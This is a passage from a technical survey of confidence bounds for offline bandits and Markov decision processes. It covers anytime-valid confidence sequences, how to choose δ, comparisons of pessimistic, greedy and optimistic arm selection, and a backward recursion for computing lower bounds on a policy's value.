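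Stopping rules can make the fixed-n guarantee fail completely. In the hospital example, about 170 patients were enough for the new rule's lower bound to pass the current rule's, provided that the trial's size was set beforehand. The guarantee no longer applies if the hospital recalculates the bound after every patient and stops as soon as it is high enough. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a running average will eventually stray above its mean by more than any fixed multiple of 1/√n. With unlimited patients, a lower bound that subtracts such a multiple from the average is therefore certain to exceed the true value at some point. This may take a very long time, but the probability that it has happened grows with every recalculation.

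*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier work on a related problem. The methods sample a tabular MDP, calculate intervals for its transition probabilities, and repeat until the resulting bounds on the value are narrow enough. Kueffner and colleagues found that most of these methods reuse the full failure probability in every round, which invalidates their proofs of correctness.

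### Bounds that hold for every n

Shin and colleagues picture a table of independent rewards, with one column per arm, filled in before the experiment begins. The nth pull of an arm reveals the nth entry in its column. The algorithm can control how many entries it reads in each column but cannot change them. So a bound that holds for the first n entries, for every n at once, also holds at whatever count the algorithm reaches. A sequence of such intervals is called a confidence sequence, or a time-uniform or anytime-valid bound. *Sharp Non-Asymptotic Analysis of the Penalized Challenger in β-EB-TCI for Bernoulli Bandits* (2026) uses this argument with KL intervals, dividing the failure probability between the arms and then substituting the counts that the algorithm produced.

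The simplest construction is a union bound over n. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) allows a failure probability of δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²) at each n. These sum to δ, because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. The width becomes

√( ln(π²n²/(6δ)) / (2n) ),

which is 0.093 at n = 1,000. The union bound is wasteful here because the averages after 1,000 and 1,001 pulls are nearly identical, and it pays for each as though they were unrelated.

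Howard and colleagues avoid most of this waste by bounding the whole path of the average at once. For rewards between 0 and 1, fix a number λ > 0 and define

W_n = exp( λ Σ(r_i − r) − nλ²/8 ).

W starts at 1, and Hoeffding's lemma implies that, whatever has happened so far, its next value is no larger in expectation than its current one. It behaves like a gambler's wealth in a game that is fair or worse. Ville's inequality says that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, for every n at once,

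r̂ − r < ln(1/δ)/(λn) + λ/8.

If we choose λ to minimize the right-hand side at n = 1,000, the bound that is valid at every n has width 0.039 there, the same as the fixed-n bound. But the term λ/8 does not shrink as n grows, so the width stays above 0.019 however much data arrives.

To get a width that shrinks to zero, Howard and colleagues split the counts into blocks (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, and so on), use a different λ in each, and divide δ between the blocks. There are only about log₂ n blocks up to n, so the union bound adds a term of order ln ln n instead of ln n. Their published example is for 1-sub-Gaussian rewards. Halving it for rewards between 0 and 1 gives the one-sided width

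0.85 √( (ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(5.2/δ)) / n ),

which is 0.062 at n = 1,000. With 20 arms, replacing δ with δ/20 raises this to 0.074. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that no bound of this kind can shrink at a faster rate than √(ln ln n / n).

Howard and colleagues recommend this "stitched" formula only when a simple expression is essential. Another of their methods averages W over many values of λ, which gives a mixture bound. Its normal version has the width

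√( (n/4 + ρ) ln( (n/4 + ρ)/(ρδ²) ) ) / n,

where the analyst sets ρ in advance. The table uses ρ = 30, which is close to the best value for n = 1,000, and δ = 0.05 throughout.

| Method | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed n | 0.122 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| Union bound over n | 0.252 | 0.093 | 0.033 |
| Single λ, set for n = 1,000 | 0.213 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| Stitched | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
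| Normal mixture, set for n = 1,000 | 0.190 | 0.048 | 0.016 |

The mixture bound is at least as narrow as the stitched bound at all three counts, even though it covers errors in both directions and the other rows cover only one. The stitched bound becomes narrower only at much larger counts. For most purposes, then, an analyst who roughly knows the final sample size can monitor the data continuously with a modest increase in width.

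Kueffner and colleagues tested several confidence sequences on tabular MDPs and found that they outperformed union bounds. Their software needed on average one fiftieth as many samples as the previous best tool. Part of that reduction came from other changes, including a new way to decide where to sample.

### Recent anytime-valid bounds

A confidence sequence holds at every sample size, however large, but a drug trial enrols a finite number of patients. In *Confidence Horizons*, Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) obtain narrower intervals by requiring validity only for sample sizes from m to Δm, where the analyst fixes Δ in advance. Setting Δ = 1 gives the ordinary large-sample interval for a single n, and letting Δ grow without limit gives a confidence sequence. The guarantee is approximate and improves as m grows, so it is weaker than Hoeffding's when m is small.

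The Hoeffding width is another source of slack. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) lists time-uniform alternatives that can be narrower, including empirical Bernstein sequences and "betting" sequences. Betting sequences test each candidate mean by betting against it and discard it if the bets win too much money. These alternatives require more choices, such as the betting strategy.

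Much of the recent work deals with off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy, the logging policy, gathered. The standard tool is the importance weight π(a)/h(a), where π(a) is the probability that the policy of interest picks action a and h(a) is the probability that the logging policy picked it. If the policy of interest always pulls one arm, and the logging policy pulled that arm with probability 1/5, each reward from the arm is multiplied by five and every other reward by 0. The expected value of the average weighted reward is the arm's true mean, even if h changed from round to round in response to earlier rewards.

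Large weights make importance-weighted averages unstable. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe a trial that gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Almost all the nonzero weights are 5, yet the width of a Hoeffding-type bound would depend on the maximum weight of 1,000. Their confidence sequences use the observed variance instead and don't require a known maximum.

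They do require h(a) to be positive for every action that the new policy might take. This excludes logs from UCB algorithms, which give all arms but one a probability of 0 in each round. For such logs, separate bounds for each arm still work if they account for every possible number of times the arm was picked. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compares the two approaches for an average over several groups. Bounding each group separately needs no recorded probabilities and allows any sampling rule based on past data, but it divides δ between the groups and needs continued sampling from all of them. Weighting avoids dividing δ, but it needs the probabilities and works less well when some are small.

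*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) applies the weighted bounds to a choice between m policies. Each policy gets a confidence sequence with failure probability δ/m, and the analyst discards a policy once its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. With probability at least 1−δ, this never discards an optimal policy, however often the analyst checks the bounds. If the best policy leads the runner-up by Δ, the time needed to identify it grows in proportion to (ln m + ln ln(1/Δ))/Δ² as Δ shrinks. Adding candidates therefore increases the time only slightly, while halving the lead roughly quadruples it. The result assumes that the policies' values don't change over time and that the weights don't become increasingly unstable.

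The policy under evaluation may be a learning algorithm, whose behaviour depends on the rewards it receives. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) reports that, in this case, intervals from methods for independent data and from existing off-policy methods often contain the true value much less frequently than stated. It proposes fitting a simulator to the log, running the algorithm in the simulator, and widening the interval to allow for the simulator's errors. The guarantee for this interval is also a large-sample one.

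For tabular MDPs, *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs anytime-valid intervals for quantiles of a policy's total reward, not only its mean. It also proves a lower limit on the length of such intervals. Its intervals match this limit in rate, so they can be shortened by at most a constant factor.

### Choosing δ

The width grows slowly as δ shrinks, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. For one arm with 1,000 pulls, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.000001 increases the fixed-n width from 0.039 to 0.083.

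How small δ should be depends on how much harm a failure would do. With mean rewards between 0 and 1, a wrong bound can lead to a loss of at most 1, so failures add at most δ to the average loss. Xiao and colleagues bound the average sub-optimality of the pessimistic choice by a width term plus δ. With 20 arms and 1,000 pulls of the best one, this bound is 0.159 at δ = 0.05, 0.133 at δ = 0.01 and 0.142 at δ = 0.001. By this measure, the conventional δ of 0.05 is too large. If a failure could kill a patient, the average is the wrong measure, and a much smaller δ is worth the extra width.

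Repeated decisions also call for a smaller δ. A company that makes a fresh comparison every week at δ = 0.05 may get two or three wrong sets of bounds a year. Dividing the 0.05 between the 52 weeks makes each width about 52% larger and limits the probability of any failure that year to 5%. Dann, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Certificates*, give an algorithm for tabular MDPs that reports an interval for its current policy's value before every episode. With probability at least 1−δ, all the intervals are correct, however many episodes there are. Each interval is for the expected reward, so the reward in a particular episode may fall well outside it.

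The analyst must choose δ before seeing the data. If they try 1%, find that the new policy doesn't pass, and then try 5% and 10%, δ depends on the rewards, and the guarantee for a fixed δ no longer applies.

δ is also not the probability that a particular decision is wrong. Suppose a company tests 1,000 new policies against a baseline with a known value. Of these, 990 are exactly as good as the baseline, so switching to them only wastes money, and 10 are so much better that the test always detects them. Each lower bound fails 5% of the time. On average, the company adopts 49.5 of the useless policies and all 10 good ones, so 83% of its switches are mistakes, although every bound met its 95% guarantee. If all 1,000 policies had been better than the baseline, none of its switches would have been mistakes, with the same δ. The proportion depends on how many good policies there were to begin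 with.

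## Should one pick the arm with the highest lower bound?

Picking the arm with the highest lower bound is a sound final choice when the log has many records of at least one good arm. It can be a poor choice when all the good arms have few records, and no rule is best for every log.

### What each rule guarantees

On the good event, every arm's mean r(a) lies between r̂(a) − b(a) and r̂(a) + b(a). Let p be the pessimistic pick, the arm with the highest lower bound. For any arm a,

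r(p) ≥ r̂(p) − b(p) ≥ r̂(a) − b(a) ≥ r(a) − 2b(a).

The first step holds because p's lower bound is correct, the second because no arm has a higher one, and the third because r̂(a) is at most b(a) below r(a). Now let q be the optimistic pick, the arm with the highest upper bound. The same three steps with upper bounds give

r(a) ≤ r̂(a) + b(a) ≤ r̂(q) + b(q) ≤ r(q) + 2b(q).

The greedy pick g has the highest plain average, which gives the middle step in r(a) ≤ r̂(a) + b(a) ≤ r̂(g) + b(a) ≤ r(g) + b(g) + b(a). When a is the best arm a*, these inequalities bound each rule's sub-optimality.

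| Rule | Loss is at most | The limit is small when |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 2b(a*) | the best arm has many records |
| Greedy | b(a*) + b(g) | the best arm and the picked arm both have many records |
| Optimistic | 2b(q) | the picked arm has many records |

Xiao and colleagues describe the pessimistic inequality as folklore that they couldn't trace to an earlier paper.

The pessimistic guarantee holds for every arm a, so it can be useful even if the best arm has few records. Suppose the best of three arms has a mean of 0.75 and 20 records, while another has a mean of 0.72 and 5,000 records. With δ = 0.05, applying the guarantee to the best arm limits the loss to 0.69. Applying it to the other arm lowers the limit to 0.03 + 2 × 0.022 = 0.074, which is the gap between the two means plus twice that arm's confidence width.

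The pessimistic guarantee can also be written as a loss of at most r(a*) minus the best arm's lower bound, so an extremely low bound on any other arm does no harm. The 2025 survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* draws the general lesson that a learner who maximises lower bounds loses value only by underestimating the optimal policy.

The learner can't compute 2b(a*) without knowing which arm is best, but it can limit its loss estimate by subtracting the pick's lower bound from the highest upper bound among the other arms. In the earlier example, with the bounds clipped to the range from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.449 for the pessimistic pick X (1,000 pulls), 0.539 for the greedy pick Y (50 pulls) and 0.899 for the optimistic pick Z (4 pulls).

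### Why optimism suits exploration

The optimistic limit, 2b(q), is weak for a final choice because the rule often picks q for its large bonus. For Z the limit is 1.55, which exceeds the range of the rewards. But a learner that can keep playing gets a new record of q each time it picks q, so b(q) shrinks. An arm whose mean is Δ below the best can stay the optimistic pick only while 2b(q) ≥ Δ, that is, while it has at most 2 ln(2A/δ)/Δ² pulls. With three arms, δ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.1, this is about 960 pulls, or somewhat more with a width that holds at every n.

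The pessimistic limit doesn't improve in this way, because playing p adds no records of a*. The discussion of clipping gave an extreme case, in which the LCB rule never discovers an untried arm. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* shows that the rule can also permanently miss a best arm that has some pulls in the log, if every other arm gives a constant reward.

Let A be the number of arms and m the smallest number of logged pulls of any arm. Over a long run of T rounds, the worst-case total loss is √(AT) for the UCB rule and T/√m for the LCB rule, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With three arms, m = 4 and T = 10,000, these expressions give about 170 and 5,000. For a single round, both rules have a worst-case loss of order 1/√m.

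Even for a single round, however, pessimism does better when judged against the logging policy. If we average the pessimistic inequality over all arms, weighting each by its share of the log, we find that for X, Y and Z the pick's mean is at most 0.12 below the logging policy's value. An arm with few records has a large b but little weight, so it adds little to this figure. The optimistic rule has no comparable protection, because it can pick an arm with four records over one with 1,000 satisfactory records.

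### How the greedy choice fails

Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a problem in which the best arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and every other arm gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the log contains 950 records of the best arm and one record of each of 50 others. The chance that at least one of those 50 records has a reward of 1 is 1 − 0.75⁵⁰, which is more than 99.9999%. In that case the greedy rule picks such an arm and loses 0.25 in expected reward, although the best arm makes up 95% of the log. With δ = 0.05, the best arm's lower bound is 0.437 and the lower bound of an arm with one record is at most −0.95, so the LCB rule picks the best arm.

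In the formal version of this result, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct, for every log size N of at least 500 records, a bandit in which the best arm has a 91% share and the greedy choice still loses almost 0.3 on average. More data doesn't help in this sequence of problems because the number of arms grows as well, and is always N³. A log of 500 records comes with 125 million arms, nearly all of them untried.

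If the arms and their shares of the log stay fixed while the log grows, every arm's average converges to its mean and the greedy rule's loss goes to zero. The result therefore matters when there are many arms with few records each. In the example above, if there were only one rare arm, with one record, the greedy rule would choose wrongly only a quarter of the time.

For the LCB rule, Rashidinejad and colleagues turn the limit 2b(a*) into a rate. The best arm's expected number of records is at least N/C*, where C* is the coverage coefficient, and it rarely has fewer than half that many. Substituting N/(2C*) into the width gives

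loss ≤ 2 √( C* ln(2A/δ) / N ),

with probability at least 1−2δ if N ≥ 8C* ln(1/δ). The extra δ covers the chance that the log contains unusually few records of the best arm. With δ = 1/N, the average loss is also of order √(C*/N), up to a logarithm.

When C* is at least 2, no method can have a better worst-case rate. The proof uses two problems, each with two arms. The first arm has a known mean of 1/2. The second makes up 1/C* of the log and is slightly better than the first arm in one problem and slightly worse in the other. The log has only about N/C* records of the second arm, which is too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than √(C*/N), so any method must often choose the wrong arm in at least one of the problems.

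### When the most-played arm does better

That argument breaks down when C* is below 2, because the best arm then has an expected share of more than half the log. Someone who knows this can ignore the rewards and pick the arm with the most records. This fails only if the best arm happens to make up half the log or less, and Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the average loss by

exp( −N · kl(1/2 ‖ 1/C*) ).

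With two arms, C* = 1.25, N = 100 and δ = 0.05, the best arm's expected share of the samples is 80%, and the average loss from picking the most-played arm is at most about 2×10⁻¹⁰. The high-probability upper bound on the LCB rule's loss is about 0.47.

These figures exaggerate the difference in performance because 0.47 is a loose upper limit. If the log splits 80 to 20 between the two arms and rewards are 0 or 1, the LCB rule picks the rarer arm only when its average reward is at least 0.166 higher than the other arm's. Under a normal approximation, the rule's average loss is then at most about 0.002. This is still far worse than 2×10⁻¹⁰, but the difference would matter in few applications.

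Picking the most-played arm also requires knowing that C* is below 2, meaning that whoever produced the log chose the best arm more than half the time. In the hospital example, following this rule means keeping the current treatment even if all 20 trial patients recover. If the new treatment is better, C* is far above 2, so the requirement is not met.

With no penalty, the LCB rule is the greedy rule, and with a very large one it picks the most-played arm, because the averages stop mattering. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no penalty level is optimal both for C* below 2 and for C* of 2 or more. For C* below 2, making the loss exponentially small would require ln(1/δ) to grow like a power of N. But there is a problem with C* = 6 in which the loss is of order √(ln(1/δ)/N), so a penalty that large gives a worse rate than √(1/N).

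Suppose one arm has 100 records, another has 500, and the arm with 100 is better. With δ = 0.05, the LCB rule picks the better arm only if its sample average is at least 0.082 higher than the other's. With δ = 10⁻¹², it must be at least 0.21 higher.

### Several contexts

The picture changes in a contextual bandit, which has several states, called contexts, but no effect of actions on later states. A hospital that treats mild and severe cases separately faces such a problem if each patient needs only one decision. Here Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the LCB rule has the best possible worst-case rate for every C*, up to logarithms. With S ≥ 2 contexts, the rate is

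√( S(C*−1)/N ) + S/N.

The change occurs partly because the most-played action is no longer safe. Let C* = 1.25 again, and suppose that 80% of future patients are mild cases and 20% are severe. The log may consist of 64% mild cases with the right treatment, 16% severe cases with the right treatment and 20% severe cases with the wrong one. Each right treatment then appears in the log at 0.8 times the rate at which the optimal policy uses it, as C* = 1.25 requires. But the most-played treatment for severe cases is the wrong one. If the right treatment always works and the wrong one never does, the loss from choosing the most-played treatment approaches 0.2 as the log grows. A rule that uses the rewards soon finds the right treatment.

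The other reason is that, with more than one context, no method can have an exponentially small worst-case loss. A context that makes up 1/N of the cases has about a 37% chance of being absent from a log of N records. The learner must then guess which arm to pick in that context, and a wrong guess can add up to 1/N to the average loss over future cases. With a single context, the chance that the log lacks the best arm falls exponentially with N.

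The LCB rule's rate depends on C* − 1 instead of C* because the rule gets most contexts right when the log is nearly expert. If the best action has at least ten times as many records as all the others combined, its penalty is so much smaller that the rule almost always picks it, whatever the gap between the means. The remaining contexts make up a share of future cases that is of order C* − 1. With 10 contexts, 10,000 records and C* = 1.01, the formula gives 0.0042, while applying the single-context argument to each context gives about 0.033. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

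The penalty in the theorem is √(2000 ln(2SA/δ)/N(s,a)), about 63 times as wide as Hoeffding's. With 10 contexts, 3 actions and δ = 0.05, it exceeds 1 until a context-action pair has about 14,000 records. The theorem establishes how the loss scales, but its constants are so large that it is little help in choosing a penalty for a log of ordinary size.

### The worst case with fixed counts

According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), optimism-based approaches are "inherently inapplicable" to logged data because the learner can't explore. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records for each arm and compare rules by their average loss under the worst possible reward distributions for each rule. They call a rule minimax optimal if no other rule has a much smaller worst-case loss. By this standard, even the optimistic rule is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors,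 as are the pessimistic rule, the greedy rule and every rule that adds or subtracts less than the full width.

If the arm with the fewest records has m of them, each of the three limits in the table above is at most twice that arm's width, so each rule's loss is at most of order 1/√m, up to logarithms. No rule can do better in the worst case, because the problems under comparison include one in which that arm is slightly better than the rest and one in which it is slightly worse, and m records are too few to tell them apart. For X, Y and Z, the worst case depends on the four pulls of Z and not on the thousand pulls of X.

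*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* explains that this doesn't contradict the results of Rashidinejad and colleagues, because they fix C* and Xiao and colleagues don't. A cap of 1.1 on C* excludes every problem in which a rare arm is best, so choosing a rare arm is a mistake in all the problems that remain.

### Which logs favour which rule

Xiao and colleagues also bound the loss on individual problems. The LCB rule does well if at least one good arm has many records. The UCB rule does well if, for some good arm, all the worse arms have many records, because the learner can then rule them out. The bound for the greedy rule is small only when a good arm and all the arms worse than it have many records, in which case the other two rules also do well.

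The LCB rule's condition is easier to meet. Suppose someone picks five of ten arms at random, samples them heavily, and barely samples the rest. The LCB rule then has a better bound than the UCB rule for every one of the 252 possible sets except the five worst arms. With two arms and one picked at random to be sampled heavily, the LCB rule has the better bound with probability one half.

Simulation results were consistent with these comparisons. In bandits with 100 arms, the LCB rule did best when the log was concentrated on the best or tenth-best arm, and the UCB rule did best when the log contained very few records of the top arms. As the number of arms increased, the share of problems on which the LCB rule did best approached 100%.

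That share depends on how the researchers drew the problems. Random selection models a log made by people who had no idea which arms were good. If they had some idea and acted on it, the LCB rule is likely to do even better. But if the log comes from an investigation into treatments that had gone wrong, it may cover only bad arms.

Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can match the best method on every problem. For any rule, there is a problem on which some other minimax-optimal rule has a far smaller loss, and the ratio between the two losses grows without limit as the amount of logged data grows. The proof uses two problems, each with two arms whose rewards are normally distributed. Arm 1 is better in one problem and arm 2 in the other. A rule that leans towards arm 1 does extremely well in the first problem and worse in the second, and no single rule can match, in both problems, the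 rule that leans towards the better arm.

The ratio can be large even when both losses are tiny. With 100 pulls of each arm, the means in this construction are 1 and 0, and the greedy rule errs with probability below 10⁻¹². The rule biased toward the better arm errs even less often. The theorem rules out a universally best method, but it doesn't show that a sensible method will have a large loss on these problems.

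### Is the case for pessimism circular?

Xiao and colleagues propose a weighted criterion to separate the three rules. For each problem, they divide a rule's loss by the error a good estimator would make in estimating the best arm's mean if the best arm were known. This error is roughly 1/√n, where n is the best arm's number of records. A loss of 0.1 therefore counts for more if the best arm has 10,000 records than if it has 10. Under this criterion, the LCB rule's worst weighted loss is at most of order √(ln N). The worst weighted loss of the UCB and greedy rules can exceed that by any factor.

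The criterion nearly restates the preference for pessimism. It divides the loss by 1/√n, and the LCB rule's loss is at most 2b(a*), where b(a*) is 1/√n times a logarithmic factor. The division therefore cancels the 1/√n in the LCB rule's bound and leaves only twice the logarithmic factor.

One can test this with the mirror-image criterion, which divides each loss by the error in estimating the mean of the least-sampled arm other than the best. The UCB rule's loss is at most twice the largest width among those arms, so its weighted loss now stays within a logarithmic factor. The LCB rule's weighted loss is unbounded, since the rule can choose a bad arm with a million records over a best arm with one. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one criterion to the other.

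The choice between the two criteria has to depend on the application. The first suits someone who expects the log to contain many good decisions and would find it inexcusable to do worse than those decisions, as is often the case with records of professional practice. The second suits someone who has thoroughly documented what doesn't work. Xiao and colleagues make a similarly modest claim, describing their result as a characterisation of pessimism that shows the rule is beneficial when the log is informative about the best arm's value.

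Another justification comes from decision theory, in which people whose preferences satisfy certain axioms should maximise the worst plausible value. But one of the axioms is uncertainty aversion, so this argument also assumes some of the caution it is meant to justify.

A more direct reason to pick the arm with the highest lower bound applies when the decision maker has to promise a result. When the bounds hold, the chosen arm's value is at least its lower bound, so this choice maximises what they can promise. The greedy choice is the arm with the highest average, and that average tends to overestimate the arm's value (the optimiser's curse). The decision maker could instead promise the greedy arm's lower bound, but it is usually smaller than the highest lower bound.

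### The Bayesian objection

Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, argue that maximising a lower bound is the wrong way to keep regret small. They start from a prior distribution over the arms' means and use the log to update it to a posterior. The regret of a pick is the best arm's mean minus the pick's mean. Regret is still uncertain once the log is known, because the means are still uncertain. They therefore look for the pick with the smallest upper bound on regret that holds with posterior probability 1−δ.

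A simplified version of their counterexample has two arms. The first has a known mean of 0.5, and the second has a normal posterior with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1. With δ = 0.1, the second arm's lower bound is 0.6 − 1.28 × 0.1 = 0.472, so the LCB rule picks the first. With probability 90%, the regret is below 0.228 for choosing the first arm and below 0.028 for choosing the second. The average regrets are 0.108 for the first arm and 0.008 for the second. The LCB rule rejects the second arm because its mean might be well below 0.6, but the mean is equally likely to be that far above 0.6, and choosing the first arm forgoes that possible gain.

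If the aim is to minimise average regret, the optimal choice is the arm with the highest posterior mean, with no penalty for uncertainty. This is because the expected mean of the best arm doesn't depend on the pick.

Petrik and colleagues also propose an algorithm, BRMOB, that minimises upper limits on the regret and may pick an arm at random. Randomising helps when arms look alike. For example, suppose the mean rewards of two arms have independent normal posteriors with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1. The 90th percentile of regret is 0.181 if one arm is always chosen, but 0.116 if each is chosen with probability 1/2 and the random choice is valued at the average of the arms' true mean rewards.

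In experiments on synthetic problems with between 5 and 100 arms, averaged over 100 runs, BRMOB had the lowest regret overall. The greedy rule, which here used posterior means, beat an LCB method called FlatOPO. FlatOPO's penalty is very large, at 7.6 posterior standard deviations in the problems with 5 unknown parameters and 24 in those with 50, so it does not represent pessimistic methods well. But Petrik and colleagues also tried other penalties, and none made FlatOPO better than the greedy rule. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) also reports that a greedy policy outperformed a pessimistic one on average over problems drawn from the prior.

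All these experiments gave the learner the prior that generated the problems. The benefit is clear in the earlier log with 50 rare arms, where the greedy rule chose a rare arm because of a single lucky reward. Suppose the learner's prior for each arm is Beta(1,3), which has the correct mean of 1/4 for the rare arms. After one reward of 1, a rare arm's posterior mean is 0.4, and the greedy rule correctly prefers the well-tested arm at about 0.5. With a uniform prior, the rare arm's posterior mean is 0.67, and the rule wrongly chooses it, as before.

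The reply to the objection is that the LCB guarantee holds for every fixed set of means, so it doesn't depend on a prior being right. A small Bayesian regret is a guarantee about means drawn from the posterior, and the regret can still be large for a particular set of means that was unlikely under the prior. Petrik and colleagues draw this distinction themselves. They also show that, with a normal posterior, the LCB rule is the optimal way to pick a single arm if the aim is a high value with probability 1−δ rather than a small regret.

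For the hospital with 16 recoveries among 20 trial patients, the choice could depend on the prior. A uniform prior gives the new rule a posterior mean of 0.77, which favours switching from the current rule's 0.70. If experience with earlier innovations suggested a Beta(65,35) prior, with a mean of 0.65, the posterior mean would be 0.675, which favours staying. The LCB rule keeps the current treatment without using a prior, but on the good event it may forgo an improvement of up to 0.315 in the recovery rate.

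## How is the lower bound computed when decisions come in sequence?

The analyst computes a lower bound on a policy's value in a Markov decision process by working backwards from the last step and subtracting a penalty at every step. Suppose the analyst chose the policy π before seeing the data, the horizon is H, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. For action a in state s at step h, the empirical model contains the average reward r̂_h(s,a) and the transition frequencies P̂_h(s'|s,a).

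### The backward recursion

After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so the lower bound V⁻_{H+1}(s) is 0 in every state. Then, for h = H, H−1, …, 1, the analyst computes

Q⁻_h(s,a) = max{ 0, r̂_h(s,a) + Σ P̂_h(s'|s,a) V⁻_{h+1}(s') − b_h(s,a) },

V⁻_h(s) = Σ π_h(a|s) Q⁻_h(s,a).

The first line adds the estimated reward at this step to the average lower bound on the rewards that follow, then subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty in both. The second line averages over the actions that π takes in state s. The result, V⁻_1(s), is the lower bound on the policy's value from starting state s. If starting states vary and the analyst has to estimate how often each one occurs, the bound also needs a penalty for the uncertainty in that estimate.

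The optimistic recursion adds b instead:

Q⁺_h(s,a) = min{ H−h+1, r̂_h(s,a) + Σ P̂_h(s'|s,a) V⁺_{h+1}(s') + b_h(s,a) }.

V⁺ starts at 0 after the last step and is again the average of Q⁺ over the policy's actions. The cap H−h+1 is the number of steps left, counting step h, which is the largest total reward the policy could still collect. As in a bandit, replacing every reward r with 1−r turns one recursion into the other. The lower bound on the total remaining reward equals H−h+1 minus the upper bound on the sum of 1−r over the remaining steps.

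At step h of H, an action with no records in a given state gets a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of H−h+1. Both bounds cover all the remaining steps, because without records the analyst doesn't know where the action leads. If the policy takes such an action at step 3 of 10, the lower bound counts the last eight rewards on that path as 0.

Both recursions evaluate a policy specified in advance. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use a version that takes the highest Q⁻ in each state instead of averaging over π's actions, so it constructs a policy as it runs. That policy depends on the data, so the proof below doesn't cover it.

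### Deriving the penalty

Take one state-action pair at step h, and suppose the log has n records of it. For record i, with reward r_i and next state s'_i, define

Y_i = r_i + V^π_{h+1}(s'_i).

Y_i is the recorded reward plus the true value of continuing with π from the recorded next state. The analyst can't compute Y_i, because V^π is unknown. But V^π_{h+1} is a fixed function, since neither the policy nor the MDP depends on the data, so the Y_i are ordinary random draws with mean Q^π_h(s,a). Their average is r̂_h(s,a) + Σ P̂_h(s'|s,a) V^π_{h+1}(s'), because averaging over the records weights each next state by how often it occurred.

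Each Y_i lies between 0 and H−h+1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with a range of H−h+1 instead of 1. If the bounds involve M such averages in total, we can set

b_h(s,a) = (H−h+1) √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1−δ, all M averages are then within their own b of Q^π_h(s,a), which we call the good event. Evaluating a policy that picks one action in each of S states at each of H steps requires M = SH averages. Evaluating a second policy usually adds more averages, even for state-action pairs that both policies use, because the value of continuing depends on the policy.

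The factor H−h+1 accounts for the effect a single transition can have on all later rewards. Suppose H = 10 and the first action leads either to a state from which the policy earns 1 at each of the nine remaining steps or to one from which it earns nothing. If the estimated probability of reaching the good state is 0.05 too high, the estimated value is 0.45 too high. An error of 0.05 in the first step's mean reward would change the estimated value by only 0.05.

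Since Y_i contains both the reward and the next state, a single b covers the errors in both. Rashidinejad and colleagues also combine the two in their good event. Bounding the errors separately would give ranges of 1 and H−h, which add up to the same range, but would double the number of events to cover. With 10 states and 10 steps, the doubling would make the penalty about 4% wider. If the rewards are known, as Chi and colleagues assume, the range falls to H−h and the last step needs no penalty.

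A cruder method bounds the error in the whole transition distribution. Dann and colleagues note that this increases the width by a factor of √S, which is more than three for 10 states. But the bound holds for every function of the next state at once, including ones computed from the data.

### Conditions on the log

The main condition is that each reward and next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. Jin and colleagues call such a dataset compliant with the MDP. Whoever collected the data could have chosen actions in any way, even by running an exploration algorithm that improved its policy from one episode to the next.

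The number of records of each state-action pair is random, but it doesn't depend on the outcomes being averaged if the episodes are independent, the logging policy was fixed, and the analyst keeps separate estimates for each step. Once we know which states and actions occurred up to step h, the counts for that step are fixed, and the rewards and next states that follow are still independent draws. If the logging policy changed in response to earlier episodes, the analyst needs a width that holds for every n.

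The same is true if the transition probabilities don't change over time and the analyst therefore pools records from different steps. A patient who returns to the same state after a dose generates another record of that state, so the number of records depends on where the earlier transitions led. Dann and colleagues pool steps this way, and their width includes a ln ln n term like the one in the stitched bound.

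### Why the result is a lower bound

On the good event, V⁻_h(s) is at most V^π_h(s) for every state and step. The proof is by induction, starting after the last step, where both are 0. Suppose the claim holds at step h+1. Then, for any action a that π may take in s,

r̂_h(s,a) + Σ P̂_h(s'|s,a) V⁻_{h+1}(s') − b_h(s,a)

≤ r̂_h(s,a) + Σ P̂_h(s'|s,a) V^π_{h+1}(s') − b_h(s,a)

≤ Q^π_h(s,a).

The first inequality uses monotonicity. The transition frequencies are never negative, so replacing each next state's lower bound with its true value can't reduce the average. This holds for every dataset, even if the estimates are inaccurate.

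The second inequality uses concentration and is the only probabilistic step. On the good event, the average of the Y_i exceeds its mean, Q^π_h(s,a), by at most b, so subtracting b gives at most Q^π_h(s,a).

The true Q^π_h(s,a) is never negative, so raising a negative result to 0 keeps it a lower bound. Averaging over the policy's actions then gives V⁻_h(s) ≤ V^π_h(s), and repeating the argument for each earlier step extends the bound to step 1. The proof for the upper bound reverses both inequalities and uses the cap instead of the floor of 0.

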